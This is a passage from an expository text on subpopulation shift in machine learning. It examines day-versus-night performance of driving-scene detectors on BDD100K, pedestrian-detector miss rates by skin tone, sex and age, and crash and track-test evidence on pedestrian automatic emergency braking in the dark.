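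They then trained a small classifier on different mixtures of these prompts. When all the training prompts were in standard English, it was 95.0% accurate on average and 68.2% accurate on the worst of twelve groups defined by dialect and label. When dialect prompts made up 0.5% of the training data, worst-group accuracy was 84.6% with standard training, 90.8% with equal sampling of the groups and 91.5% with group DRO. These differences are uncertain because the results varied by 17 to 20 points between runs. When dialect prompts made up 1% of the data, worst-group accuracy exceeded 99% with all three methods.

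With about 4,150 training prompts, 1% is only about 42 prompts across all five dialects. Each rewritten prompt kept the label of the original, so annotators' views of the dialect could not affect the label. Under these conditions, the failure came from missing data, and a few examples fixed it. The Twitter datasets, by contrast, contained plenty of AAE, but with labels that made it look offensive, so more data with the same labels would have reinforced the error. The failure may also be harder to fix in real writing, since dialect text from a single language model is probably more uniform than what people write.

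None of these experiments tests the strongest models of late 2026 on ordinary comments that AAE speakers both wrote and judged. Such a test would need about 700 harmless comments in each dialect to reliably detect the difference if a model wrongly flagged 10% of those in standard English and 15% of those in AAE.

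## BDD100K: recognising road scenes by day and by night

The hypothetical driving models A and B were both far less accurate at night than by day. BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 driving videos, can be used to check whether real models are too. As Yu, Chen and colleagues (2018) describe in *BDD100K*, tens of thousands of drivers recorded the 40-second videos in New York, the San Francisco Bay Area and other parts of the United States. Annotators labelled the frame ten seconds into each video, drawing boxes around objects of ten types, including cars, pedestrians and traffic lights, and tagging the weather, the kind of scene and the time of day.

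Of the 69,863 labelled training images in BDD100K, 36,728 (53%) are tagged as daytime, 27,971 (40%) as night and 5,027 (7%) as dawn or dusk, and the rest have no defined time (Becker, Weiss and Hübner, 2026, *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*). Night images are therefore common in the full dataset, and researchers who want a skewed mixture have to create one by leaving night images out.

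### Naming the objects in an image

Koh and colleagues considered BDD100K for their benchmark but left it out because the change from day to night did not hurt their model. They trained it in the standard way to answer nine yes-or-no questions about each image, such as whether it contains a bus, a pedestrian or a traffic light. Average accuracy over the nine questions was 87.1% on new images from the same mixture of day and night, and 89.7% on non-daytime images alone. If the non-daytime images in the two test sets were equally easy, accuracy on daytime images must have been about 85%, roughly five points lower than on non-daytime images. Subpopulation shift is usually illustrated with the opposite result, in which a model does worse in poor light.

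However, nearly half of the 64,993 training images were non-daytime, so the model had about 31,000 of them to learn from. The result is weak evidence of how a model would perform after seeing only a few hundred.

The task was also easy to do in the dark. Koh and colleagues suggest that recognising from its tail lights that a car is present is easier than drawing an accurate box around it. A model also needs to recognise only one car to answer correctly. Becker and colleagues counted about ten vehicles on average in a night image of a city street, so a model could miss nine of them and still be right.

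The contents of the images may also have helped accuracy at night. City images in BDD100K show an average of 2.9 people by day and 1.0 at night. Suppose that 60% of day images and 30% of night images contained a pedestrian (both figures are invented). A program that always answered "no pedestrian" would be right 40% of the time by day and 70% at night. Average accuracy over nine such questions can therefore be higher at night even if the model recognises objects less reliably.

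### Finding each object

A detector has to find every object and draw a box around it. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area shared by the detector's box and the annotator's, divided by the total area the two boxes cover. A detection counts as correct if the object type is right and the IoU is high enough. Average precision (AP) summarises the share of detections that are correct as the detector lowers its confidence threshold to find more objects. It combines all object types, so it doesn't show how many pedestrians a detector misses or whether a car would brake for them.

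Yu and colleagues trained the same detector, Faster R-CNN, on three sets of 30,000 images. They scored it with a strict form of average precision (AP) that averages over overlap requirements from 0.5 to 0.95.

| Training images | AP, daytime | AP, non-daytime | AP, all test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daytime only | 30.6 | 23.6 | 28.1 |
| Non-daytime only | 25.9 | 25.3 | 25.6 |
| Random mixture | 29.5 | 26.0 | 28.3 |

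The detector trained only on daytime images scored 7.0 points lower on non-daytime images. This is strictly a domain generalisation problem, since the training set contained no night images. The weakness barely shows in the overall scores, even though nearly half of the test images are non-daytime. Overall, the daytime detector scored only 0.2 points below the one trained on the mixture, because its advantage on daytime images nearly makes up for its losses on the rest.

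The table also shows that training on 30,000 non-daytime images instead of 30,000 daytime ones raised the non-daytime score by only 1.7 points. The random mixture raised it by 2.4 points with about half as many non-daytime images, presumably because the daytime images helped too. On these figures, the lack of non-daytime training images accounts for about a third of the 7.0-point gap. The other 4.6 points remained when the detector had trained on many such images, which suggests that the scenes themselves were harder.

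That estimate may understate the value of night data. The comparison used equal numbers of images, but night images contain fewer objects to learn from. By Becker and colleagues' counts, night images contain an average of 0.7 people and 9.5 vehicles, compared with 1.9 people and 11.8 vehicles in daytime images. The day and night test images also show different streets and traffic, so darkness may not be the only reason the night images are harder.

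Becker and colleagues provide some evidence that darkness changes a detector's behaviour more than bad weather does. They took a small detector trained on general photographs, ran it on BDD100K without further training, and recorded how its detections and false alarms changed with the confidence threshold. They then measured how far these results were from those on clear days. For vehicles, the distance was 0.41 to 0.50 on overcast, rainy and snowy days, about the same as between two samples from the same conditions. On clear, rainy and snowy nights it was 1.77 to 2.36. The gap between day and night remained when they compared vehicles of similar size in the image.

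A separate threshold for night images helped little, raising the F1 score (which combines precision and the share of objects found) by at most 0.014 across all vehicles. The detector's ranking of possible vehicles was itself worse at night.

### Labelling every pixel

In semantic segmentation, a model assigns every pixel to a class such as road, person or sky. In *Dark Model Adaptation*, Dai and Van Gool (2018) tested a model trained on Cityscapes, a set of daytime images from German cities. On 50 night images from Switzerland, it had a mean IoU of 35.2 over 19 classes. For segmentation, IoU compares the pixels the model assigns to a class with those the annotators assigned to it.

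They wanted to improve this score without labelling night images for training, so they used twilight as a bridge. The daytime model first labelled images from civil twilight, the brightest stage. Dai and Van Gool then trained it further on the daytime images, with their human labels, and on the twilight images, with the labels it had just produced:

$$\min_\phi\; \frac{1}{l_0}\sum_{i=1}^{l_0} L\big(\phi(x_i^0),y_i^0\big) + \frac{\lambda}{l_1}\sum_{j=1}^{l_1} L\big(\phi(x_j^1),\hat y_j^1\big)$$

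Here $\phi$ is the model and $L$ is the loss. The $l_0$ daytime images $x^0$ have human labels $y^0$, and the $l_1$ twilight images $x^1$ have labels $\hat y^1$ predicted by the model. The constant $\lambda$ was 1, so both sets counted equally. The new model then labelled images from the next, darker stage, and the process continued until the sky was almost fully dark.

Mean IoU at night rose to 38.6 after the first stage, 39.9 after the second and 41.6 after the third. When the original daytime model labelled all the twilight images at once, the score reached only 39.1. Its labels for the darkest images contained more mistakes, and the next model was trained on those labels.

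The gain of 6.4 points shows that the training data caused part of the original failure. The experiment can't show how much, because Dai and Van Gool had no daytime score from the same roads and camera. Some of the original weakness may have come from the move from Germany to Switzerland. Dai and Van Gool write that night performance was still much worse than daytime performance, and they blame both the missing night labels and the greater variety of night scenes.

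The night scores also excluded pixels that were too dark for the annotators to identify with confidence, which probably inflated the results. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2019) addressed this in *Guided Curriculum Model Adaptation and Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Semantic Nighttime Image Segmentation*. They annotated 151 night images for a new dataset, Dark Zurich, and devised a score that includes regions people cannot recognise.

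### A test set with 100 night images

A skewed test set can lead engineers to choose the wrong model even when one with good night training is available. Hashemi, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) show this in *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation*. They compared two detectors on a test set of 1,000 day images and 100 night images from BDD100K. One detector had trained on 5,000 day images, and the other on the same images plus 5,000 night images. The scores are mean AP with a required overlap of 0.5 (mAP@50), so they are not comparable with those of Yu and colleagues.

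| Detector's training images | Day images | Night images | 1,000 day and 100 night | Same set with more real night images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day only | 0.526 | 0.354 | 0.467 | 0.427 |
| Day and night | 0.517 | 0.411 | 0.462 | 0.443 |

The day-only detector scores slightly higher on the skewed set. Adding real night images to the test set reverses the order, the same reversal as with models A and B, although neither detector has changed. If overall scores were weighted averages of the day and night scores, the detector with night training would lead once night images made up about 14% of the test set. They make up 9% of the skewed set. This estimate is rough because AP ranks the detections from all images together, and the actual scores on the skewed set are well below the weighted averages of 0.510 and 0.507.

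The day-only detector's lead of 0.005 could easily be due to chance. Even so, results on the skewed set give an engineer no reason to prefer the detector that is 0.057 better at night.

The detector with night training had also seen twice as many images. But the extra images didn't improve its daytime score, so the gain at night probably came from their content rather than their number. The gain closed a third of the day-only detector's gap of 0.172, about the same share as in the experiment by Yu and colleagues.

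Hashemi and colleagues found a much larger failure in a second test, of whether a classifier could tell if a wildlife camera had photographed an animal. Most of these cameras' night images are greyscale infrared. A classifier trained on daytime images had an F1 score of 0.711 on day images and 0.073 on night images. On a test set of 864 day images and 100 night images, it scored 0.705. A classifier that had also trained on night images scored slightly lower on that set, at 0.694, even though it scored 0.445 on night images.

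The proposed remedy is to fill the gap in the test set with artificial night images. A model that matches images with text first finds the existing night images, so nobody has to tag them. Its precision and recall on BDD100K were both 98%. An image generator then turns daytime images into night ones while keeping the scene the same. With these images added, the test set ranked the two detectors in the same order as the test set with more real night images did.

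The artificial images also help separate the effect of darkness from that of differences in traffic, since they show the same streets and vehicles as the daytime originals. On them, the day-only detector's score fell from 0.526 to 0.372, close to its 0.354 on real night images. This suggests that the look of the images caused most of the drop, though some of it may reflect blurring rather than darkness. The generator lost fine detail, and the detector scored nearly the same (0.366) on images from a generator trained on the wildlife photographs instead.

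### Training for night without night labels

Labelled daytime images are plentiful, so one approach is to convert them into night images for training and reuse their bounding boxes. In *Bridging Day and Night*, Li, Tan and Tan (2026) point out that because night images contain lights, a generator trained to make images look like night adds tail lights and traffic signals where there were none. These false objects have no boxes, so a detector trained on the converted images learns to treat similar lights as background.

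Their generator includes a component that looks for such objects outside the labelled boxes, and a training penalty that discourages them. They report that this improved mAP on BDD100K by 15.5%, and by 31.7% for classes such as traffic lights. But the method still needs labelled boxes on real night images to learn what objects look like at night.

Another approach uses a large model to label real night images for training a small model, which is more practical to run in a car. Lavoie, Mahmoud and Waslander (2025) introduce one such method, DINO Teacher, in *Large Self-Supervised Models Bridge the Gap in Domain Adaptive Object Detection*. They attach a detector to the largest version of DINOv2, a family of pretrained image models also used in the Waterbirds experiments, and train only the detector on Cityscapes. The combined model then labels the night images. The small model trains on Cityscapes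 with human labels and on the night images with the combined model's most confident labels. It also learns to represent parts of each image much as a smaller DINOv2 model does.

Their night images come from ACDC, a driving dataset recorded in fog, rain, snow and darkness.

| Detector and training data | mAP@50 on ACDC night images |
|---|---|
| Small, Cityscapes only | 19.7 |
| Small, 400 night images with human labels only | 24.6 |
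| Small, Adaptive Teacher (an earlier method in which the detector generates its own night labels) | 29.5 |
| Small, DINO Teacher | 36.4 |
| Small, Cityscapes and night images, all with human labels | 37.2 |
| Large, Cityscapes only | 39.4 |

Human labels for the night images raised the small detector's score by 17.5 points, from 19.7 to 37.2. Without those labels, DINO Teacher achieved 95% of that gain and Adaptive Teacher 56%. The test set has only 106 night images, so the 0.8-point difference between DINO Teacher and training with human labels could be due to chance.

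These percentages measure how well the methods replace night labels. They are not shares of the gap between day and night, because Lavoie and colleagues report no clear-daytime score for ACDC. On BDD100K, real labelled night images closed only about a third of that gap. If the same held for ACDC, a method that fully replaced the labels would still leave most of the gap. DINO Teacher also scored lower at night than in the other three ACDC conditions, where it scored 39.0 in rain, 56.8 in snow and 68.6 in fog.

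The large detector, which trained only on Cityscapes after its pretraining, did better than the small one trained with human night labels. Pretraining on a huge image collection, which probably included night scenes, seems to have helped at least as much as 400 labelled night images. A shortage of night images in the driving data therefore matters less if the model has already learned from enough other images.

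*Semantically Compatible Knowledge Distillation for Cross-Domain Object Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, a paper from August 2026, reports a method that beats DINO Teacher by 1.9 points at night, the smallest gain among the four conditions, and by 9.5 points in rain. Both papers also report results on BDD100K, 47.8 for DINO Teacher and 48.6 for the newer method. Because these results come only from daytime images, they measure how well a detector copes with new places and cameras but not how well it works at night.

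## Pedestrian detectors: who is missed, and in what light

The day and night scores for BDD100K combine all pedestrians. Some researchers have also split driving images by the apparent skin tone, sex or age of the people in them, to find out whether detectors miss some groups more often than others and whether darkness widens the difference.

### Skin tone and the fit of the box

Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, added skin-tone labels to BDD100K. They used the Fitzpatrick scale, which describes how readily skin burns in the sun, and grouped its six types into lighter (1–3) and darker (4–6).

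Labels for small figures were inconsistent, even when the same annotator judged the same image twice. The researchers therefore kept only people whose boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels, roughly 60 pixels wide and 170 high. Three crowd workers judged each of 4,979 such people in the training images, and at least two agreed on lighter or darker skin for 3,513 of them. The researchers labelled 487 people in the validation images themselves, 387 with lighter skin and 100 with darker.

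They then ran eight publicly available detectors on the validation images. All eight had learned from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs.

| Average precision over eight detectors | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|
| Required overlap 0.75, everyone | 67.1 | 55.9 |
| Required overlap 0.75, partly hidden people left out | 74.6 | 62.1 |
| Required overlap 0.5, everyone | 92.0 | 91.4 |
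| Required overlap 0.5, partly hidden people left out | 94.9 | 94.8 |

The large gap appears only under the strict overlap requirement. This suggests the detectors found darker-skinned people about as often as lighter-skinned ones but drew boxes around them less accurately. Labelling conventions may have contributed, because BDD100K's boxes often include a person's umbrella or suitcase and COCO's generally don't. A detector trained on BDD100K itself had a smaller gap, 59.8 to 53.5.

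Wilson and colleagues tested whether crowding or darkness explained the gap. If darker-skinned people had more often been partly hidden in crowds, leaving out partly hidden people should have narrowed the gap, but it grew from 11.2 to 12.5 points. Darkness did not explain it either, since the detector trained on BDD100K still had a gap of 5.5 points in daytime images alone, compared with 6.3 in all images. The paper's counts also give no sign that darker-skinned people appeared more often at night (15 of 90, compared with 69 of 366 lighter-skinned people). The detector scored higher on darker-skinned people at night, but 15 people are too few to support much of a conclusion.

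The training images contained about 3.5 times as many lighter-skinned people as darker-skinned people, so the researchers also tried reweighting. Tripling the weight on darker-skinned people raised the detector's score on them from 53.5 to 58.3, but its score on lighter-skinned people also rose, from 59.8 to 63.4. The extra weight may have made the detector better at recognising people in general.

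The sample was too small to establish whether the gap was real. The researchers estimated that confirming a true gap of five points would take about 12,000 lighter-skinned and 4,000 darker-skinned people. All eight detectors showed the gap, but they were all tested on the same 100 darker-skinned people. The gap also appeared in the larger training set, which is somewhat better evidence.

Later papers have sometimes misreported this result. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) cites Wilson and colleagues for 2.8% lower precision on darker-skinned people in low light. But that figure matches the gap Wilson and colleagues found over all images, and their few night results point the other way.

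### Eight detectors and their miss rates

*Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses a metric more closely related to safety, the miss rate, which is the share of people in the images that a detector fails to find. A person counts as found at an IoU above 0.5, so the detector's box can fit loosely.

They tested four general object detectors and four designed for pedestrians on 8,311 images from CityPersons, BDD100K and the day and night parts of EuroCity Persons. Two annotators independently labelled the images, and an arbitrator settled disagreements. This produced 16,070 labels for sex and 20,115 for age (adult or child), all judged from appearance. There are 3,513 skin-tone labels, exactly as many as in Wilson and colleagues' training set, so they are probably the same labels. If so, the skin-tone results cover only people who appear large in the image.

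The table averages the published miss rates within each type of detector.

| People | General detectors | Pedestrian detectors | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 7.0% | 33.6% | 20.3% |
| Female | 7.8% | 35.2% | 21.5% |
| Adults | 9.3% | 38.2% | 23.7% |
| Children | 34.9% | 52.9% | 43.9% |
| Lighter skin | 6.2% | 54.1% | 30.1% |
| Darker skin | 3.6% | 55.8% | 29.7% |

Averaged over all eight detectors, the differences by sex and skin tone are small, and the paper treats neither as a significant disparity. The skin-tone average is small because opposite results nearly cancel out. The general detectors missed lighter-skinned people more often, significantly so in three cases, while most of the pedestrian detectors missed darker-skinned people slightly more often.

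Every detector missed children more often than adults, and the difference was significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. Faster R-CNN, one of the two best detectors, had a low overall miss rate but still missed 26.1% of children, compared with 5.2% of adults.

### A skin-tone gap that disappeared

The first version of *Bias Behind the Wheel* led to a different headline about skin tone. An August 2023 press release from King's College London, *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists*, reported that detection was just over 7.5% more accurate for light-skinned pedestrians. It said that low light widened the gap and that a shortage of dark-skinned people in training data was a major cause.

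By April 2024 the researchers had revised the paper to emphasize age in its abstract. In the revised results, the average skin-tone difference was 0.44 points, in the opposite direction. At night, the detectors missed lighter-skinned people more often, by 3.2 points.

The revised abstract gives no reason for the change. The gap between adults and children stayed at about 20 points, so the researchers probably changed something specific to the skin-tone analysis rather than how they counted misses overall. A copy of the press release from September 2025 still carried the old figure without a correction.

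The researchers' revised results no longer show the gap that the training-data explanation was meant to account for. That explanation had seemed plausible because lighter-skinned people far outnumber darker-skinned people in BDD100K.

The revised results are also incomplete. Crowd workers could not agree whether 1,466 of the 4,979 large pedestrian figures had lighter or darker skin. A person in deep shadow is hard to label and presumably hard to detect, so the night comparison probably leaves out many of the people for whom skin tone might matter most.

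These results also don't show how commercial cars perform. Georgia Tech, where Wilson and colleagues worked, acknowledged that they could not examine the industry's models and training data, which are not public. The Atlantic has nevertheless stated that self-driving cars are "less able to detect people of color." In 2026, The Argument's *No, Waymos aren't racist* traced that statement back through its citations and concluded that it appears to be entirely false.

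### Equal by day, unequal at night

The next table splits the average miss rates in *Bias Behind the Wheel* by time of day. Each pair of rows comes from a different set of labelled people, so comparisons are fair only within a pair.

| People | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Female | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Adults | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Lighter skin | 27.3% | 47.2% |
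| Darker skin | 27.2% | 44.0% |

By day, the detectors missed men and women equally often. At night, all eight missed women more often, six of them significantly, and the average difference was 3.4 percentage points. The published rates imply that only about 19% of the men and 22% of the women appeared in night images, so the overall difference is 1.2 points. If half of all encounters with pedestrians took place at night, the overall difference would be about 1.7 points.

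The paper does not establish why the gap appears at night. Low contrast explains at most part of it. The miss rate for women was 1.3 points higher than for men in the lowest-contrast images, 1.6 points higher in the middle band and 0.9 points lower in the highest. Men and women may also have differed in their clothing or their distance from the camera. Rain raised the miss rate for both sexes, with no significant difference between them, so harder conditions don't always affect one group more.

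The general rise in misses after dark seems to be partly a training problem. Three of the pedestrian detectors, ALFNet, CSP and MGAN, missed an average of 28% of adults by day and 59% at night, while the four general detectors missed 8% and 13%. Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested detectors with the same three names and report that theirs were trained on CityPersons, a daytime dataset. If *Bias Behind the Wheel* used the same versions, a lack of night examples probably explains some of the three detectors' steep rise in misses.

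Splitting people by two attributes at once produces small groups, as it did for comments that mention two identities. The percentages for children are consistent with a total of 591 children, only 71 of them in night images. In a group of 71, a miss rate of 63% has a standard error of 5.7 points. The gap between children and adults grew from 22.5 points by day to 25.5 at night, but chance could easily account for that increase. The relative gap shrank, with detectors missing children 2.2 times as often as adults by day and 1.7 times as often at night. Reducing the standard error to 1.5 points would require about 1,000 children photographed at night.

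### Posture, hidden legs and a control for size

Khoshkdahan and colleagues looked at how people stood and which body parts were visible. Their dataset contains 194,909 pedestrians in 31 European cities, each more than 60 pixels tall, with annotations for 17 joints and the direction the body faces. They used a program to work out the position of the legs and elbows from the joints. The table gives differences in miss rate, averaged over eight detectors, counting only detections with a confidence of at least 0.25.

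| Detectors missed these people more often | Than these | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| Straight legs close together, usually standing | Legs apart or a knee bent | 6.8 |
| Elbows straight | An elbow bent | 4.9 |
| Seen from the side | Seen from the front | 3.0 |
| Seen from the side | Seen from behind | 6.3 |
| A hip, knee or ankle hidden | That joint visible | 21.1 |
| A shoulder, elbow or wrist hidden | That joint visible | 12.2 |
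| An eye, ear or the nose hidden | That part visible | 4.7 |

The side view matters because it often shows someone crossing the road. Rarity alone explains the results poorly. The detectors missed people with straight elbows more often than people with bent ones, even though straight elbows were three times as common. The view from behind was the rarest of the three views and the easiest to detect. These proportions come from the test images, but other collections of street scenes probably have similar ones.

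A difference between postures could be due to distance if people standing still tended to be farther from the camera. Khoshkdahan and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on people more than 110 pixels tall, about half of them. Every gap stayed in the same direction, and none of the average gaps for legs, elbows or viewpoint changed by more than 1.5 points. The control is coarse because people above 110 pixels still vary in size, but it shows that the people who appeared smallest did not cause the gaps.

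YOLOv12-S, a small general detector, missed different people after further training on CityPersons. At a confidence threshold of 0.75, the gap between the two leg positions fell from 12.6 to 6.8 points, but the gap between side and rear views grew from 7.7 to 11.5.

### Why detectors miss children

Children are rare in these datasets, at about 3% of the people with age labels, and they are also small. *Bias Behind the Wheel* attributes the gap mainly to size, because children tend to have smaller bounding boxes than adults, and the people detectors miss also tend to have small boxes. This makes size a likely cause, but the comparison doesn't measure how much of the gap it explains.

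Size could in principle explain the whole gap between adults and children. Suppose a detector misses 40% of people below a certain height in pixels and 5% of taller ones, regardless of age. If 12% of adults and 85% of children fall below that height, the detector will miss 9% of adults and 35% of children, the same as the averages for the four general detectors. These shares are invented, and the real ones may be closer together.

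The researchers also checked whether the imbalance between adults and children affected their result. They randomly removed up to 80% of the adults from the test data, and the gap persisted. This doesn't test whether too few children in the training data caused the failure, because the detectors weren't retrained. Removing adults at random also doesn't change the expected miss rate for the remaining adults.

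A better test would compare children and adults who have the same height in pixels and are equally visible. A 1.2-metre child 20 metres away looks about as tall as a 1.8-metre adult 30 metres away. If a detector missed the two equally often, size would explain the gap. If it still missed the child more often, the cause might be the child's proportions or the shortage of children in the training data. Retraining with more children would help distinguish these causes. Khoshkdahan and colleagues controlled for height but did not split people by age.

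Occlusion needs the same treatment. A parked car that hides an adult's legs may hide a child up to the shoulders. Occlusion of the lower body raised the miss rate more than any other kind.

Size probably explains much of the gap, since the gap appears across such different detectors and datasets. That would weaken the case for blaming the training mixture, but the gap would still be harmful. In the example, the child is ten metres closer than the adult when both have the same height in pixels, so a car that detects them at that height has less room to stop for the child.

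## Emergency braking and self-driving cars on dark roads

Tests on photographs show that detectors miss more pedestrians after dark, but not whether cars hit more people as a result. Crash records can help answer that for pedestrian automatic emergency braking (AEB), which detects a person ahead and brakes if the driver doesn't. *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk* (Cicchino, 2022) compared the crash records of cars with and without pedestrian AEB. Cicchino works at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation that car insurers fund.

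### The same models with and without the system

Cicchino chose 2017–2020 models on which pedestrian AEB was optional. She combined police crash reports from 18 states with insurance records of how long owners had insured each vehicle. The reports included 1,483 pedestrian crashes.

Cars with the system had 24.0 pedestrian crashes per 100,000 insured vehicle years, 42% fewer than the 41.6 for cars without it. Part of that gap arose because the two groups contained different mixes of cars. Nissans had high crash rates with or without the system, and the published rates imply that they made up about 16% of the insured time without it but only 3.5% of the time with it. Cicchino therefore compared vehicles of the same model and year, and adjusted for the driver's age and sex, the state, the calendar year and the quality of the headlights. The reduction was then 27%, with a 95% confidence interval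 from 14% to 38%.

Insurance records don't show how much of a car's driving takes place in the dark. To compare light conditions, Cicchino needed another measure of exposure, and she used crashes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind. Pedestrian AEB should have little effect on those, and a car that spends more time on unlit roads should have more of them there. Before adjustments, the comparison is an odds ratio:

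$$\text{OR} = \frac{P_1/R_1}{P_0/R_0}$$

Here $P$ is the number of pedestrian crashes and $R$ is the number of rear-end strikes, with subscript 1 for cars that have the system and 0 for cars that don't. If equipped cars had 68 pedestrian crashes for every 10,000 rear-end strikes and unequipped cars had 100, the odds ratio would be 0.68, a reduction of 32%.

Only some states recorded everything this method needs, which left 646 pedestrian crashes and 32,050 rear-end strikes.

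| Light | Share of the 646 crashes | Change in odds with AEB | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 59% | −32% | −49% to −9% |
| Artificial light, dawn or dusk | 30% | −33% | −56% to +1% |
| Dark, no street lighting | 11% | +32% | −25% to +133% |

The last row is based on only about 71 crashes. The result is compatible with a moderate benefit, no effect or even harm, so the study detected no effect on unlit roads but did not rule one out. The difference between unlit roads and daylight was statistically significant (p = 0.03), so the evidence that the system does worse on unlit roads than in daylight is stronger than the evidence for any particular estimate of its effect on unlit roads.

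The familiar 27% comes from the larger set of crashes. The overall reduction in the smaller set was 25%, and the three estimates in the table also average about 25% when weighted by their shares of the crashes.

Cicchino adjusted for speed limits, so the higher limits on many unlit roads don't readily explain the result, although she did not know how fast the cars were going. More than 70% of the crash-involved cars with AEB also had headlights that switch automatically to high beam, while most of those without AEB did not. That could have exaggerated the benefit of AEB on lit roads at night, but on unlit roads the cars with AEB showed no benefit even with this advantage.

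### Counting crashes or counting deaths

An average can also mislead when the shares of crashes on lit and unlit roads stay the same, if errors in one group do more harm. IIHS and HLDI's *Petition for Rulemaking* (2022), which asked the US government to require pedestrian AEB that works in the dark, reports that dark roads without lighting had about 14% of all US pedestrian crashes in 2020 but 36% of the fatal ones. A pedestrian crash on such a road was therefore about 3.5 times as likely to be fatal as one elsewhere.

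Let $q_g$ be group $g$'s share of crashes, $c_g$ the average harm per crash and $r_g$ the proportion of crashes that the system prevents. The proportion of total harm prevented is then

$$\sum_g h_g r_g \qquad\text{where}\qquad h_g = \frac{q_g c_g}{\sum_k q_k c_k}$$

If harm means deaths, $h_g$ is the group's share of deaths, for which the share of fatal crashes is a close substitute. Suppose the system prevents 32% of crashes in daylight or under other light and none on unlit roads:

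$$\text{all crashes: } 0.86 \times 32\% + 0.14 \times 0\% = 27.5\%$$

$$\text{fatal crashes: } 0.64 \times 32\% + 0.36 \times 0\% = 20.5\%$$

Both lines describe the same system, but it looks about a quarter less effective when measured by fatal crashes. The seven-point gap is the difference in the unlit roads' share (22 points) times the difference in effect (32%). The same arithmetic applies to a shift in the proportions of day and night driving.

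Uncertainty about how well the system works on unlit roads affects the estimate for fatal crashes more than the one for all crashes. If the system prevented 25% of crashes on unlit roads, the optimistic end of Cicchino's interval, it would prevent 31% of all crashes and 29.5% of fatal ones. If it raised crashes there by 32%, her central estimate, it would prevent 23% of all crashes and 9% of fatal ones.

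The choice of weights can change which system looks better. The next table compares two invented systems.

| Invented system | Prevented on lit roads | Prevented on unlit roads | All crashes prevented | Fatal crashes prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 32% | 0% | 27.5% | 20.5% |
| D | 28% | 20% | 26.9% | 25.1% |

A regulator would prefer C if it counted crashes and D if it counted deaths. Judging each system by its worst group would also favour D over C, but it would rank a third system that prevented 21% of crashes in every group above both. That system would prevent fewer crashes and fewer deaths than D. Weighting by harm avoids this problem, but someone has to decide how much each kind of harm counts.

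The 20.5% figure is based on the assumption that the effects for all crashes also hold for fatal ones. Cicchino's data included too few deaths to check this directly. For serious and fatal crashes together, her first and second methods gave reductions of 21% and 3%, neither statistically significant. Without the crashes on unlit roads, the estimates were 33% and 30%. This fits the pattern of smaller effects on unlit roads, but the confidence intervals were still wide.

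Speed is the main reason for doubt. Cicchino found no reduction in pedestrian crashes on roads with limits of 50 mph or more, and 48% of US pedestrian deaths in 2019 occurred on roads that were unlit, had limits that high, or both. If the system doesn't help in either condition, it would have to prevent 39% of the remaining deaths to prevent 20.5% of the total. That is plausible, because when Cicchino left out unlit roads, fast roads and turning cars, the system reduced pedestrian crashes of all severities by 45% to 49%.

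### Night tests on a track

The cars in Cicchino's data date from 2020 or earlier, and some newer ones do much better. In 2019, the motoring organisation AAA tested four models at night, and none braked for a pedestrian. It repeated the test with newer versions for *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025). Each car drove at 25 mph, with low beams and no street lighting, towards an adult dummy crossing the road at walking pace.

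| Model | Collisions avoided, 2019 | Collisions avoided, 2025 | 2025 runs without any braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota Camry | 0 of 4 | 5 of 5 | 0 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 5 | 0 |
| Honda Accord | 0 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 2 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 0 of 4 | 1 of 5 | 1 |
| Total | 0% | 60% | |

The improvement is large, but the 60% average depends heavily on which cars AAA chose, and would be 47% without the Camry. The cars range from 20% to 100%, so the average is a poor guide to what any one driver can expect.

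The Accord shows how late detection can lead to a collision. By day it avoided the dummy in all five runs and began braking at least 11 metres away. At night it sometimes failed to brake, and when it did brake, it began between 5.9 and 9.9 metres away. A car that brakes at 1 g, about the hardest braking in these tests, needs roughly 6.3 metres to stop from 25 mph. In the run where the Accord began braking at 5.9 metres, it hit the dummy at 11 mph.

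### Reflective clothing

AAA repeated the runs with the dummy in the fluorescent, reflective clothing that road workers wear. During the day, the cars avoided 95% of collisions. At night, the Accord gave no warning, never braked and hit the dummy at full speed in all five runs. The Camry still avoided every collision. Carscoops reports that the Model 3 did too, avoiding one more than when the dummy wore ordinary clothing.

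IIHS had reported a similar problem with three 2023 car models in *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). It also varied the lighting at the crossing, up to the federally recommended 20 lux. The table shows each car's average speed reduction from 25 mph with its low beams on.

| Car and road lighting | Black clothing | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips on limbs | White clothing |
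|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5, none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |
| Subaru Forester, none | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Subaru Forester, 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The reflective strips make a person's movements easy for human drivers to recognise, but the Honda CR-V and the Mazda did not slow at all for the dummy wearing them. More light did not always help. With the dummy in white, the CR-V slowed by 95% at 10 lux but only 62% at 20 lux. The Forester hit the dummy in only one run, at 10 lux with the reflective strips.

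The CR-V had earned "advanced", the second-highest grade, in IIHS's night test. The dummies in that test always wear a black shirt and blue trousers, and the cars make some runs with high beams, which helped the CR-V. A car can therefore earn a good grade for night driving and still fail on a group of pedestrians that the test leaves out. Streetsblog USA's *‘Embarrassment’: Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Still Flawed at Night* (2025) quotes AAA's research director, Greg Brannon, as saying that carmakers have become good at passing the standard tests, but their systems do less well outside them.

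### A federal rule for darkness

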